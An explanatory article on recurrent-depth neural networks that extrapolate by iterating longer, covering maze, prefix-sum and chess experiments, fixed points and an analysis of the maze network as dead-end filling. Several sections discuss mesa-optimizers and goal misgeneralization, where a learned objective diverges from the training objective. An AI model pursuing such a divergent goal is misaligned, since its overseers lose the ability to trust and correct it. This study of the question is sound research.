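# Recurrent-depth networks that solve harder problems by iterating longer

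## Background: repeated layers, fixed points and inner optimizers

A recurrent-depth network is a neural network that repeatedly applies the same block of layers to an internal state before it answers. Ordinary networks have a fixed stack of layers, so every problem gets the same number of processing steps. A recurrent-depth network can run for ten rounds on one problem and a thousand on another. Researchers have trained such networks on mazes, number puzzles, box-pushing games and ordinary text. Some networks trained only on easy problems can solve harder ones when they run for longer. In many recurrent-depth networks, the internal state and the answer stop changing after enough rounds.

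Some AI safety researchers worry that training may produce networks that search for solutions by a criterion nobody wrote down. A network that iterates until it is done is a natural place to look for this kind of search.

### Why depth limits an ordinary network

A feed-forward network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it using parameters learned in training, and passes the result on. A network with four layers computes f4(f3(f2(f1(x)))) for every input x. Thousands of operations can happen at once inside a layer, but layer 3 cannot start until layer 2 has finished. The number of layers therefore limits the length of any calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

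*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on each other, so the solver has to work through them in order. A pile of easy puzzles may take as much total work as a single hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy pile. Wider layers are like extra processors. They can sometimes make up for missing depth, but the width needed may grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns the worst case. Many practical instances may have shortcuts.

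*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies how much depth transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, need to decide whether a path joins two dots in a diagram of dots and lines. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for diagrams of every size. But Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for diagrams of up to 128 dots, and 80 layers for up to about 2.1 billion. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but training might not find them. In their experiments on a related task, recognizing patterns in strings, the depth needed in training grew roughly as the theory predicts.

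They get past the limit by repeating a block of middle layers, with the number of repeats growing as the logarithm of the input size. The same parameters then work for inputs of any size. The number of repeats has to grow because a block that always runs eight times is an ordinary network of fixed depth whose layers share parameters.

### The update and the readout

Call the input x and the internal state, or latent state, s. The latent state is a vector or a grid of numbers. A recurrent-depth network computes

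s(t+1) = f(s(t), x)

where f is the shared block, and each application of f is one iteration, or loop. After T iterations a separate part of the network, the readout H, turns the state into an answer, y = H(s(T)). The starting state s(0) may be all zeros, random numbers or an encoding of the input.

T has no effect on the number of parameters, so a user can raise it after training. Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, did this with a 7-million-parameter network for hard mazes. With the 16 layer applications it had in training, it solved 82.9% of them. With 24 applications and the same parameters it solved 87.1%. (Their network picks one of two layers at random for each application, which is a looser kind of recurrence than the equation above, but the separation of depth from size is the same.)

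The input x appears in every update, not only at the start. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), which presents a language model of this kind, explains why by comparison with gradient descent, which finds a low point of a function by taking repeated small steps downhill. Each step uses the slope at the current point, and the slope depends on the data. If the data entered only through the starting point, where the process ended would depend on where it began.

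A single pass through the shared block updates every position of the input at once, so it may accomplish several steps of the task, such as moves through a maze, or less than one. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns against equating iterations with task steps, and counts the transitions a task requires separately from the passes through the block.

### Extra iterations and extra written tokens

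Language models can also spend more computation on a hard question by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, which is usually called chain of thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) defines both this procedure and the looped transformer, a recurrent-depth network built from transformer layers. Each step of chain of thought appends one token (a word or piece of a word) to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. An iteration of a looped transformer instead recomputes the latent state at every position and produces no text.

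Looping and chain of thought suit different problems. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, which can be done in three rounds of four, two and one. Xu and Sato prove that a looped network can work round by round if it is large enough to handle a whole round at once, while their construction for chain of thought does one addition at a time. Chain of thought has its own advantage because a model can choose tokens partly at random, which lets it estimate how many solutions certain problems have when a deterministic loop cannot efficiently count them exactly.

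A model can also combine written reasoning with looping. *LoopCoder-v2*, a 2026 paper on a looped model for writing code, reports that adding written reasoning and a second loop together improved the model more than the sum of their separate gains. The combination makes it harder to tell from the written reasoning how much computation the model did. In a construction from *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), one written token summarizes many consecutive steps inside the loop, so a short trace can accompany a long calculation.

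### A worked example: square roots

Hero of Alexandria described a rule for square roots in the first century that has the same form as the update above. To find the root of a, start with a guess s and repeat

s ← (s + a/s)/2

Here a is the input, s is the latent state, and the readout simply reports s. If s is above the root then a/s is below it, and the average of the two is a better guess. Starting from 1, the rule gives these values:

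| Updates | a = 2 | a = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5,000.5 |
| 2 | 1.41667 | 2,501.25 |
| 3 | 1.41422 | 1,252.62 |
| 4 | 1.41421 | 630.30 |
| 6 | 1.41421 | 177.02 |
| 8 | 1.41421 | 101.20 |
| 9 | 1.41421 | 100.0071 |
| 10 | 1.41421 | 100.0000 |

Three updates bring the guess within 0.0001 of √2. For the square root of 10,000, three updates only reach 1,252.62, and it takes ten to come within 0.0001 of 100. The first update far overshoots the root, the next few roughly halve the guess, and once the guess is close, each update about doubles the number of correct digits. The rule is the same for both problems, but the harder one needs more updates, so a version limited to three, like a three-layer network, would fail on it.

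### Fixed points, residuals, attractors and cycles

Once the guess equals √a, the rule returns √a again. A state s* with this property, f(s*, x) = s*, is a fixed point. The residual is the size of the change that one more iteration makes, ‖f(s, x) − s‖, and it is zero exactly at a fixed point.

Residuals make a convenient stopping rule because you can compute them without knowing the answer. If the square-root rule stops at the first change smaller than 0.0001, it stops after 4 updates for a = 2 and after 11 for a = 10,000. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes language models that refine their state until the residual is small. For large models, a relative measure is more practical. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) divides the change in each token's state by the size of that state and uses 2% as the convergence threshold.

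A small residual shows that the state has almost stopped changing, but the state may still be wrong. The rule s ← 3 settles after one update whatever a is, but it gives the right square root only when a is 9. There may also be no fixed point nearby. Under s ← s + e^(−s), the changes shrink towards zero while s grows forever. Real looped models can behave somewhat like this. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) cites studies in which the state keeps drifting even after the differences between successive states have become small.

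Fixed points also differ in whether iteration from nearby states approaches them. The rule s ← 2s has a fixed point at 0, but every other starting value moves away from it. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines an attractor as a set of states with a surrounding region from which iteration always brings the distance to the set to zero in the limit. Under the square-root rule, every positive start approaches the attractor √a and every negative start approaches −√a, so the rule can give two different answers to the same problem, depending on the sign of s(0).

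An attractor can also be a limit cycle, a set of states that the network keeps visiting in the same order. For example, adding a minus sign in front of the square-root rule gives s ← −(s + a/s)/2. The state then ends up alternating between √a and −√a, so the residual never approaches zero.

A block usually contains several layers, so the state can keep changing from layer to layer even after the state at the end of each iteration has settled. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in most of the looped language models tested. Each layer reaches its own fixed point, so the state follows the same path through the layers in every iteration. That path looks like a cycle on a plot, but it is not a limit cycle of the block, because the block ends each iteration in the same state.

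Settling to a fixed point is not always desirable, either. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates at every step, and a network that has to keep advancing one should not settle. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) makes this point about training methods that push every network towards a fixed point.

### When iteration must converge

There is a condition that guarantees a single fixed point and convergence to it. For a given input x, the update is a contraction if some number k, at least 0 and less than 1, satisfies

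‖f(s, x) − f(s′, x)‖ ≤ k ‖s − s′‖

for every pair of states s and s′. Each iteration then shrinks the distance between any two states to at most k times what it was. Two different fixed points cannot exist, because the update would have to leave both in place and also bring them closer together. The Banach fixed-point theorem adds that one does exist and that iteration converges to it from any start. Jeon, Lee and Choi (2020), in *Differentiable Forward and Backward Fixed-Point Iteration Layers*, used the theorem to design a network layer that iterates to its fixed point and outputs the result.

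Under this condition the residual also limits the remaining error. The distance from s to the fixed point is at most the residual plus k times that distance, so it is at most the residual divided by 1 − k. The error is no more than twice the residual when k = 0.5 but can be a hundred times the residual when k = 0.99, so a slow process may look finished well before it is.

The square-root rule is not a contraction over all positive numbers. With a = 10,000, the starting values 1 and 2 go to 5,000.5 and 2,501, which are much further apart. Above the root, the slope of the rule lies between 0 and 1/2, so the rule is a contraction there with k = 1/2, and the first update from 1 lands in that region. Being a contraction is sufficient for convergence, but many rules converge without being contractions everywhere. A trained network is not guaranteed to converge unless its designers build the condition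 in, so researchers have to run it to see whether it does.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A chess program that generates lines of play and rates the positions they lead to is an optimizer in this sense.

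On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone is not enough to tell. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no search itself and the person who designed it did the searching.

Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, usually by gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Training, not a programmer, produces the mesa-objective, which gives good results on the training examples but may diverge from the base objective elsewhere. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An objective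 of reaching red things would produce the same behaviour in those mazes, but not in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

The paper gives some reasons to expect mesa-optimizers in networks with a reusable state. Such a network can store intermediate results and keep working on them, which gives it more room to carry out a search. Also, a general path-finding procedure is shorter to write down than turn-by-turn directions through one long maze, so a training process that favours short descriptions might arrive at the procedure. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper does not present a confirmed case of a mesa-optimizer. As it acknowledges, "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and other writers define the word differently.

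A network can settle on a fixed point whether or not it is searching. Gradient descent is a fixed-point iteration, as Jeon and colleagues note, but so is the update s ← 3, which sets the state to 3 whatever it was before and involves no search. If a recurrent-depth network iterates until its state stops changing and solves a problem harder than any in its training, that alone doesn't show whether training has produced a mesa-optimizer or, if it has, what the mesa-objective is.

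## Networks trained on small mazes that solve large ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) showed that some recurrent-depth networks can extrapolate, meaning they solve problems larger or harder than any in training, by running for more iterations. Its networks extrapolated from 9×9 mazes to 13×13. A year later a revised design, again trained only on 9×9 mazes, solved most 201×201 mazes.

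### The 2021 experiments

The networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer computes a new value at each position of a grid from that position and its immediate neighbours. It uses the same rule everywhere, so it works on a grid of any size, but information travels only one position per layer. In the 2021 design, one layer encodes the problem as a latent state, the shared block has four layers, and a three-layer readout produces the answer. A network that runs the block ten times therefore has 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers. For comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks that are identical except that each repeat of the block has its own parameters.

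The first of the three tasks was prefix sums. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0. The networks trained on 10,000 strings of 32 bits, and the main tests used strings of 40 and 44 bits.

In the maze task, the input is an image with black walls, white passages, a green start and a red end, and the network has to mark the shortest path. The training set had 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 and the test set 10,000 of size 13×13. These sizes count walls as well as rooms, so the training mazes had 5×5 rooms and the test mazes 7×7. The mazes follow the format of *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), which also set the rule that a single wrong pixel makes the whole answer wrong.

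The chess task uses puzzles from Lichess, an online chess server. Each puzzle is a position with one best move, and the network has to mark the squares where that move starts and ends. Lichess rates puzzles by how often human players solve them. The networks trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and were tested on 100,000 rated above that.

At equal depth, sharing parameters helped only a little. With 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 31% of the 40-bit strings and the feed-forward ones 25%. On the larger mazes, the scores were 30% and 23%. Extra iterations helped much more, raising the recurrent networks' score on the longer strings above 90%. Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes when run for 20 iterations and more than 70% when run for 25. In chess, extra iterations produced only a small gain.

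Extra iterations let information travel further across the grid, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason they help. A 68-layer feed-forward network has the same reach as 16 iterations, yet it did much worse on the longer strings. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers, and none solved more than 53% of the 40-bit strings.

Applying the readout after every iteration shows how the answer develops. On strings, the bits became definite in order from first to last, as if someone were adding along the string. In one maze, the output showed two routes from the red square after four iterations and only the correct path after seven. At the ninth iteration, a few pixels flipped and the answer was wrong again.

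### Overthinking

Losing a correct answer by running too long is called overthinking. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues took the answer to each problem from the iteration at which the network was most confident, which partly hid overthinking in their scores. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues, largely the same group, measured accuracy at each iteration and found that it could collapse. On 13×13 mazes, networks of the 2021 kind reached 86% accuracy at around 40 iterations and then deteriorated. Networks trained on 32-bit strings also lost correct answers on easier 24-bit strings, so difficulty was not the cause.

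One suspected cause is that the networks lose information about the input. The 2021 networks receive the input x only once, when the first layer encodes it, so their update is f(s(t)) instead of f(s(t), x). If an iteration loses or distorts some of that information, later iterations can't restore it from x, and small losses can add up over hundreds of passes.

The training procedure is also suspect. It always read out the answer after the same number of iterations and did not constrain what the network did afterwards. A network could therefore do well in training with behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as a step that works only on the fifth pass, and that behaviour might be useless or harmful on the fiftieth.

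The state may also grow. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) measured the spectral norm of each layer in the repeated block, which is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch their input. Most were above 1. Stretching can compound from one iteration to the next until the numbers are too large for the computer to represent. The networks they tested already had the 2022 improvements, so those did not remove the problem entirely.

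### The 2022 remedy: recall and progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, which they call recall, gives the block the original problem, x, at every iteration. It joins x to the current state as additional channels, and an extra convolutional layer returns the combined grid to the state's usual shape. The update becomes f(s(t), x), so the network can restore any information about the problem that the state has lost.

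The second change, progressive loss, concerns training. With m as the maximum number of iterations, which was 30 in the main experiments, each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose a random n from 0 to m − 1, then a random k from 1 to m − n.
2. Run n iterations without tracking gradients, so that the training step cannot adjust what happened in them.
3. Run k more iterations with gradients, read out the answer and compute its error, L_prog.
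4. Separately, run all m iterations from the usual start with gradients and compute the error L_max.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the weighted sum

L = (1 − α) · L_max + α · L_prog

Both errors are cross-entropies. The error on one problem is −(1/N) Σ log p_i, where N is the number of positions and p_i is the probability that the network gives to the correct label at position i. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Bansal and colleagues chose it by trial for each task, using 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

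Suppose n is 12 and k is 7. The network runs 12 untracked iterations, and training then teaches the block to get from the resulting state to the right answer in 7 more. On the next batch, n might be 3 and k might be 20. A special step on the fifth iteration is a poor strategy because that iteration may be untracked, or the answer may be due after the third. An update that improves the state at any stage works better. Sometimes the untracked iterations already reach the right answer, so the block is also trained to leave a finished solution unchanged. The state could still hold a counter, since the untracked iterations begin from the usual start, but the counter would be of little use.

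### How far the 2022 networks extrapolated

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with each change alone, with both and with neither. The training problems were 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. The table gives the average peak accuracy, in percent, on harder problems.

| Network | Strings, 512 bits | Mazes, 13×13 | Mazes, 59×59 | Chess, next 100,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
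| Feed-forward | 0 | 38.2 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Recurrent, neither change | 0 | 85.6 | 0 | 78.8 |
| Progressive loss only | 11.3 | 86.1 | 0 | 82.3 |
| Recall only | 96.2 | 99.9 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Recall and progressive loss | 97.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 82.7 |

Most of the improvement on strings and mazes came from recall. Without it, no network solved any 59×59 mazes. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested a different recurrent design. When they removed the step that reinjects the input before each update, training produced a block that returned its state unchanged, and the network solved nothing.

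The benefit of progressive loss depended on the task. On strings it barely changed the accuracy but moved the peak from iteration 466 to 237. The networks need more than 100 iterations in any case, because the first bit affects the last one and information takes that long to cross 512 positions at five layers per iteration. On 59×59 mazes progressive loss added about 15 points and made separate training runs far more consistent. In chess the peaks were close together, but only the networks with both changes kept their accuracy. The others' accuracy fell substantially after about 70 iterations.

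Two variations show that the details of the loss matter. When n was fixed at 0, so that training always began from the usual start, accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97% to 90%, though separate runs varied by around 6 points. The other variation gave later iterations more weight, to penalize slow solutions. Networks trained this way solved 94% of 33×33 mazes but no 59×59 ones.

The maze networks were trained with at most 30 iterations, but they solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 when run for about 2,000. Of the 26 failures, 20 had one wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations, equivalent to 100,004 layers.

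The averages in the table exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training problems. These were one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks, so someone who trains a single network may get a worse result. All the mazes have exactly one route between any two points and start at a dead end, so the scores do not show how the network would handle a maze with loops.

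### Corrupting the state midway

If a network with recall always works from the original problem, it should recover from damage to its latent state. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13×13 mazes. An undisturbed network with both changes solved all of them, in an average of 22 iterations. When they added random noise to the state after the first iteration, the network still solved all of them, in an average of 25. It also recovered when they set the whole state to zero. The networks without recall solved no mazes after either kind of damage.

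In another test, the network ran on maze B for 50 iterations, long enough to solve it, then continued from the resulting state with maze A as its input. A network without recall has no access to the new maze. With recall and progressive loss, the network solved maze A every time, after 29 iterations on average. Starting from the solution to maze B was only slightly worse than starting normally. With recall alone, the network solved maze A 97% of the time and took 34 iterations. Progressive loss trains the block to continue from many different states, which probably explains the faster recovery.

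Changing the problem had similar results. When Bansal and colleagues moved the end of a solved maze two steps closer to the start, the network corrected the path within a few iterations. When they flipped one bit of a string it had already solved, recovery took longest for an early bit, which affects almost the whole output, and got steadily faster for bits further along.

Bansal and colleagues treated these tests as a check on whether the network continually compares its solution with the problem. Recovery is consistent with that idea but doesn't require any comparison, since the square-root rule also recovers from a bad guess without rating one candidate answer against another. The tests do show that the final answer depends far more on the current input than on the state's history, a property that later work studied as path independence.

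They also concluded that the networks converge to fixed points, because the change in the state kept shrinking, but this was mostly wrong for the maze network. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran the released version for more than 3,000 iterations. The state came within 0.01 of a fixed point on 15 of 100 mazes of size 9×9 and on none of the larger ones. Usually it ended up in a limit cycle, alternating between two points that gave the same answer. A rule that stops the network when the residual is small would never trigger in such a cycle, even though the answer no longer changes.

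The answers themselves appear stable. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every maze of this style that Knutson and colleagues tested, up to 99×99. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports a small check in which the same kind of network had solved all 32 mazes, each 9×9, by iteration 25 and still had them right at iteration 120.

### Making the training reliable

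Much of the later work deals with the role of chance in training. Two networks with the same design and data can extrapolate very differently just because they started from different random numbers. Bear and colleagues trained 30 prefix-sum networks with recall and progressive loss, and only two solved more than 90% of 512-bit strings. Their networks had 32 channels at each position instead of the original 400, and they found that narrower networks of this type are harder to train.

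They force the update to be a contraction, so that each iteration brings any two states closer together. They divide each layer's weights by slightly more than their spectral norm. They also replace the usual skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and can make the state grow, with a weighted average of the two. The part of the update that brings in x does not need this limit, because x stays the same throughout and shifts every state equally. With these constraints, 28 of 30 networks passed 90%. The shrinking factor has to stay close to 1, because otherwise the network would converge before information had crossed the grid.

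A network guaranteed to converge to a fixed point can still converge to a wrong answer. When Bear and colleagues trained constrained networks on 9×9 mazes, many learned trivial solutions that failed on larger mazes, so the researchers trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33. They also tried the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. When distances were the same in both directions, a network trained on 15 cities found tours of 30 cities with an average length of 6.0, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.5 for always going to the nearest unvisited city.

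*NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) keeps recall and drops progressive loss. Its block is a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite. In each of ten training runs on the small mazes, it solved all of the 59×59 mazes. The 2022 design averaged 91% with a standard deviation of 27 points, roughly what you would get if one run in ten failed almost completely. NeuralSolver used 53,000 parameters for mazes, compared with 784,000 for the 2022 design. It has one convolutional layer per iteration instead of five, so it needs about five times as many iterations.

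Esteves and colleagues also added an optional layer that reduces a grid of any size to a fixed number of outputs, so the network can choose an action instead of marking a path. They tested it in a game where an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. After training on images up to 20 pixels wide, NeuralSolver averaged a return of 0.98 on 128-pixel images, where the best possible was close to 1. The 2022 design with the same extra layer averaged 0.25 because its mistakes accumulated over a game.

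Other researchers kept the older architecture and changed the training loss. *Think Again Networks and the Delta Loss* (2019) had proposed rewarding a network for how much its error falls at each iteration. That alone would also reward a network for starting with a bad answer, so the loss includes the largest error from any iteration. According to Esteves and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Salle and Malmasi used this delta loss in place of progressive loss and got similar results.

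*DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) found that overthinking persisted. Networks with recall were trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 31×31 ones. One run solved nearly all of the larger mazes, while another never got past 48%. Progressive loss hardly changed the average. In chess, networks with recall alone peaked at 81% accuracy and fell to 1% by iteration 50, while adding progressive loss held accuracy at 83%. Progressive loss seems to prevent the late collapse without ensuring that a network learns a method that works on larger mazes.

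Their own method trains the network towards slightly noisy versions of the solution, rather than requiring complete certainty about every pixel, while a second network learns to distinguish the first network's answers from those targets. It reached 99.9% on the 31×31 mazes. Label smoothing, a standard and much simpler way to discourage overconfidence, reached 98.2%, so most of the improvement on mazes did not need the second network. In chess, label smoothing did nothing to prevent the collapse.

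### How much the architecture contributes

Convolution helps these networks with larger problems because it applies the same rule at every position, whatever the size of the maze. The output format also helps. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025), which tests a different recurrent network on mazes, notes that the task is easier when the output is a grid matching the input, with one yes-or-no decision per pixel.

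Looped transformers lack this built-in locality, since every position can draw directly on every other. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained some on the same 32-bit strings. The successful runs were almost perfect up to 128 bits but broke down before 256, well short of the convolutional networks' 512. The paper argues that convolution does better because it forces the calculation to move along the string at a steady pace and keeps distant bits from interfering.

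Viakhirev and colleagues argue that larger problems test a different ability from deeper ones, which need longer chains of steps. In their experiments, models had to find which points in a graph could be reached from a given start. Models that handled the training sizes failed completely on larger graphs, but some of them solved deeper problems on graphs of the training size. A big maze is both larger and deeper, so solving it depends on a rule that works at any size as well as on enough iterations.

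Progress has been much slower in chess, where the board size is fixed. In 2022, the best recurrent networks solved 83% of the 100,000 puzzles just beyond the original training set, and in 2026 they solved 85%. On harder puzzles, Bear and colleagues' constrained networks seemed to reach the same ceiling as the 2022 design. The 2022 networks solved only about 94% of new puzzles even at the difficulty they trained on, so they probably never learned a fully general method that more iterations could extend. It is also unclear how many more iterations a hard puzzle should need, since its rating measures how often people fail at it, not how many steps the solution takes.

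## What the maze network computes

In February 2023, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization, tried to work out how the 2022 maze network finds the path. The researcher wanted a small, understandable example of a mesa-optimizer. They trained the network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze for 40 iterations and plotted the output after each one. The plots show how strongly the network favours "on the path" over "off the path" for each pixel.

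From these 40 pictures the researcher inferred roughly this procedure:

1. Find the dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three of their four sides. Mark them as off the path, but mark the start and the goal as on it.
2. At each iteration, spread every mark further along its corridor.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all directions but one.
4. If they are all "off" marks, mark the junction as off the path. If any is an "on" mark, mark the junction as on the path. Then continue in the remaining direction.

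Because these mazes have no loops, step 3 never gets stuck and the network doesn't have to search for the shortest route.

The researcher later learned that this is a known method called dead-end filling. In its usual, simpler form, each round removes every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) describes the recurrent maze network in these terms. Removing a dead end leaves the solution intact and, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) notes, can turn the neighbouring square into a new dead end. Each square only needs information from the squares next to it, which suits a convolutional network. *Maze Solving with a 2D Cellular Automaton* (Varga, 2012) does this without a neural network, using a simple local rule that removes dead ends until one path remains.

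### A worked example

In this maze, S is the start, G is the goal and lines join neighbouring open squares:

```
S—A—B—C—G
  |   |
  D   E—F
      |
      H—I
```

| Round | Squares removed | Squares left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | S, A, B, C, G, D, E, F, H, I |
| 1 | D, F, I | S, A, B, C, G, E, H |
| 2 | H | S, A, B, C, G, E |
| 3 | E | S, A, B, C, G |
| 4 | none | S, A, B, C, G |

D, F and I start with one open neighbour each, so they disappear in the first round. H has two, so it stays until I has gone. E has three, so it stays until both F and H have gone. In general, a square on a side branch disappears one round after the last of the squares beyond it. The number of rounds is therefore the length of the longest side branch, measured from the solution path to its furthest dead end. In this maze the longest branch is E, H, I, which takes three rounds.

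Adding one more square beyond square I would add a round. Adding twenty more dead ends like D would not, because they would all disappear in the first round. Lengthening the corridor between S and A would also make no difference. Larger mazes tend to have longer side branches, which is why the network needs more iterations to solve them even though the rule is the same.

In the FAR AI researcher's version, the "on" marks also have to travel, so a long route takes time even if it has no side branches. One iteration of the network is also not exactly one round. Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, explains that the images show each square as 2×2 pixels. Each iteration has five layers, so it can carry information up to five pixels, or two and a half squares.

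### How far the plots support this reading

The plots make dead-end filling a plausible description, but they come from one network on one maze. They also show only the output. The latent state contains many more numbers, and the network could be doing something else there that produces the same plots.

A different maze solver shows what such hidden work might look like. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a network in which each cell sees only its immediate neighbours and cells update at random times. Its activity first spreads along many paths in parallel, then waves travel back from the dead ends and prune them. If the 2022 network had a similar exploration phase that never reached its output, the plots would miss it. (The cellular network has about 10,000 parameters and solved all the 201×201 mazes in 13,000 steps, compared with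 74% for the 2022 network.)

A better test is to find mazes where dead-end filling gives a wrong answer and see whether the network gives the same one.

### Mazes that are harder in other ways

Knutson and colleagues ran this test on the released 2022 network. They made the mazes larger, added loops, and allowed the start to have more than one exit. They also tested a second network, an equilibrium model trained to reach the same result from different starting states.

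Maze size caused the least trouble. The 2022 network solved all the larger mazes (see the previous section), and the equilibrium model did well up to about 59×59, beyond which its accuracy declined.

Mazes with loops were much harder for the networks. To create them, the researchers generated a maze without loops and opened each remaining wall with a small probability. As this probability rose from 0 to 0.04, the accuracy of both networks fell steeply, and running them beyond 30 iterations did not help. Dead-end filling also fails on these mazes. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so none becomes a dead end, and the whole loop stays in the answer. The 2022 network made the same mistake. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. These shared errors are much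 stronger evidence that the network works like dead-end filling than agreement on mazes that both solve, since any two correct methods agree there.

The equilibrium model matched far less often. Its outputs usually resembled those of dead-end filling with some pieces of the path missing.

Start positions with several exits caused a different kind of failure. Dead-end filling handles them, but when the start could be anywhere in a 9×9 maze, the 2022 network's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and the equilibrium model's fell to 94%. Accuracy dropped with each additional exit, while the share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew. Many of the mistakes were at or next to the start, but sometimes large parts of the path were missing.

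So the 2022 network has not learned dead-end filling exactly. The FAR AI researcher's version might explain some of the difference. If "on" marks spread outwards from the start, they would go down both corridors from a start with two exits, even if one leads nowhere. This could not cause errors in training, where every start had only one exit. Knutson and colleagues compared the network only with the usual form of the algorithm, so they did not test this explanation.

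They also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with loops, made by opening some of the remaining walls. Each maze has 16 walls that could be opened, so opening just 1% of them across the training set would put a loop in about 15% of the mazes. Even this greatly improved accuracy across their test mazes, but the new networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their outputs to any known algorithm.

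Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. "Mark the shortest path" and "mark everything that isn't in a dead end" give identical answers on every training maze, much like the doors that were always red in the example from Hubinger and colleagues. The first version of their paper also offers a more modest explanation. The networks learned to find the only path, and a maze with a loop may have more than one, so the task as they learned it is no longer well defined. The outputs fit both explanations, but the first assumes that the network has a goal, and its mistakes would look the same if it only followed a procedure.

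### Is dead-end filling an optimizer?

The FAR AI researcher called the algorithm "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze. But its goal can vary only in where those two points are, and the researcher thought this range was too narrow for the network to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

The label has some justification. The network receives a start and a goal, and it rules out squares until only a solution is left. Dead-end filling also lowers a score that counts 3 for each remaining square and subtracts 2 for each pair of remaining neighbours. Removing a dead end takes away one square and one pair, which lowers the score by 1, while removing a corridor square would take away one square and two pairs and raise the score by 1. Apart from the start and the goal, which always stay, the algorithm removes exactly those squares whose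 removal lowers the score. In the worked example, the score goes from 12 to 9, 8 and finally 7.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) describes a maze solver that does have a score of this general kind, called an energy. The solver has 18 parameters, learned only from solved mazes, and it looks for an answer by changing squares to lower the energy. It solved every 30×30 test maze, each of which had a single solution. The learned parameters describe a way of pruning dead ends, so a system with an explicit objective can prune.

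It doesn't have to be, and I see no sign of such an objective in the maze network's outputs.

Varga's automaton prunes dead ends with a fixed local rule that checks only how many open neighbours a square has. It never compares one route with another. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to search among possibilities using an objective represented within it. An observer can write down a score afterwards, but that score need not exist inside the network.

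The score above also poorly describes what the algorithm achieves. In the worked example, keeping only S and G would score 6, lower than the 7 for the solved maze, but S and G alone would not be a path. The algorithm stops at 7 because it never removes S or G, and removing A, B or C would raise the score.

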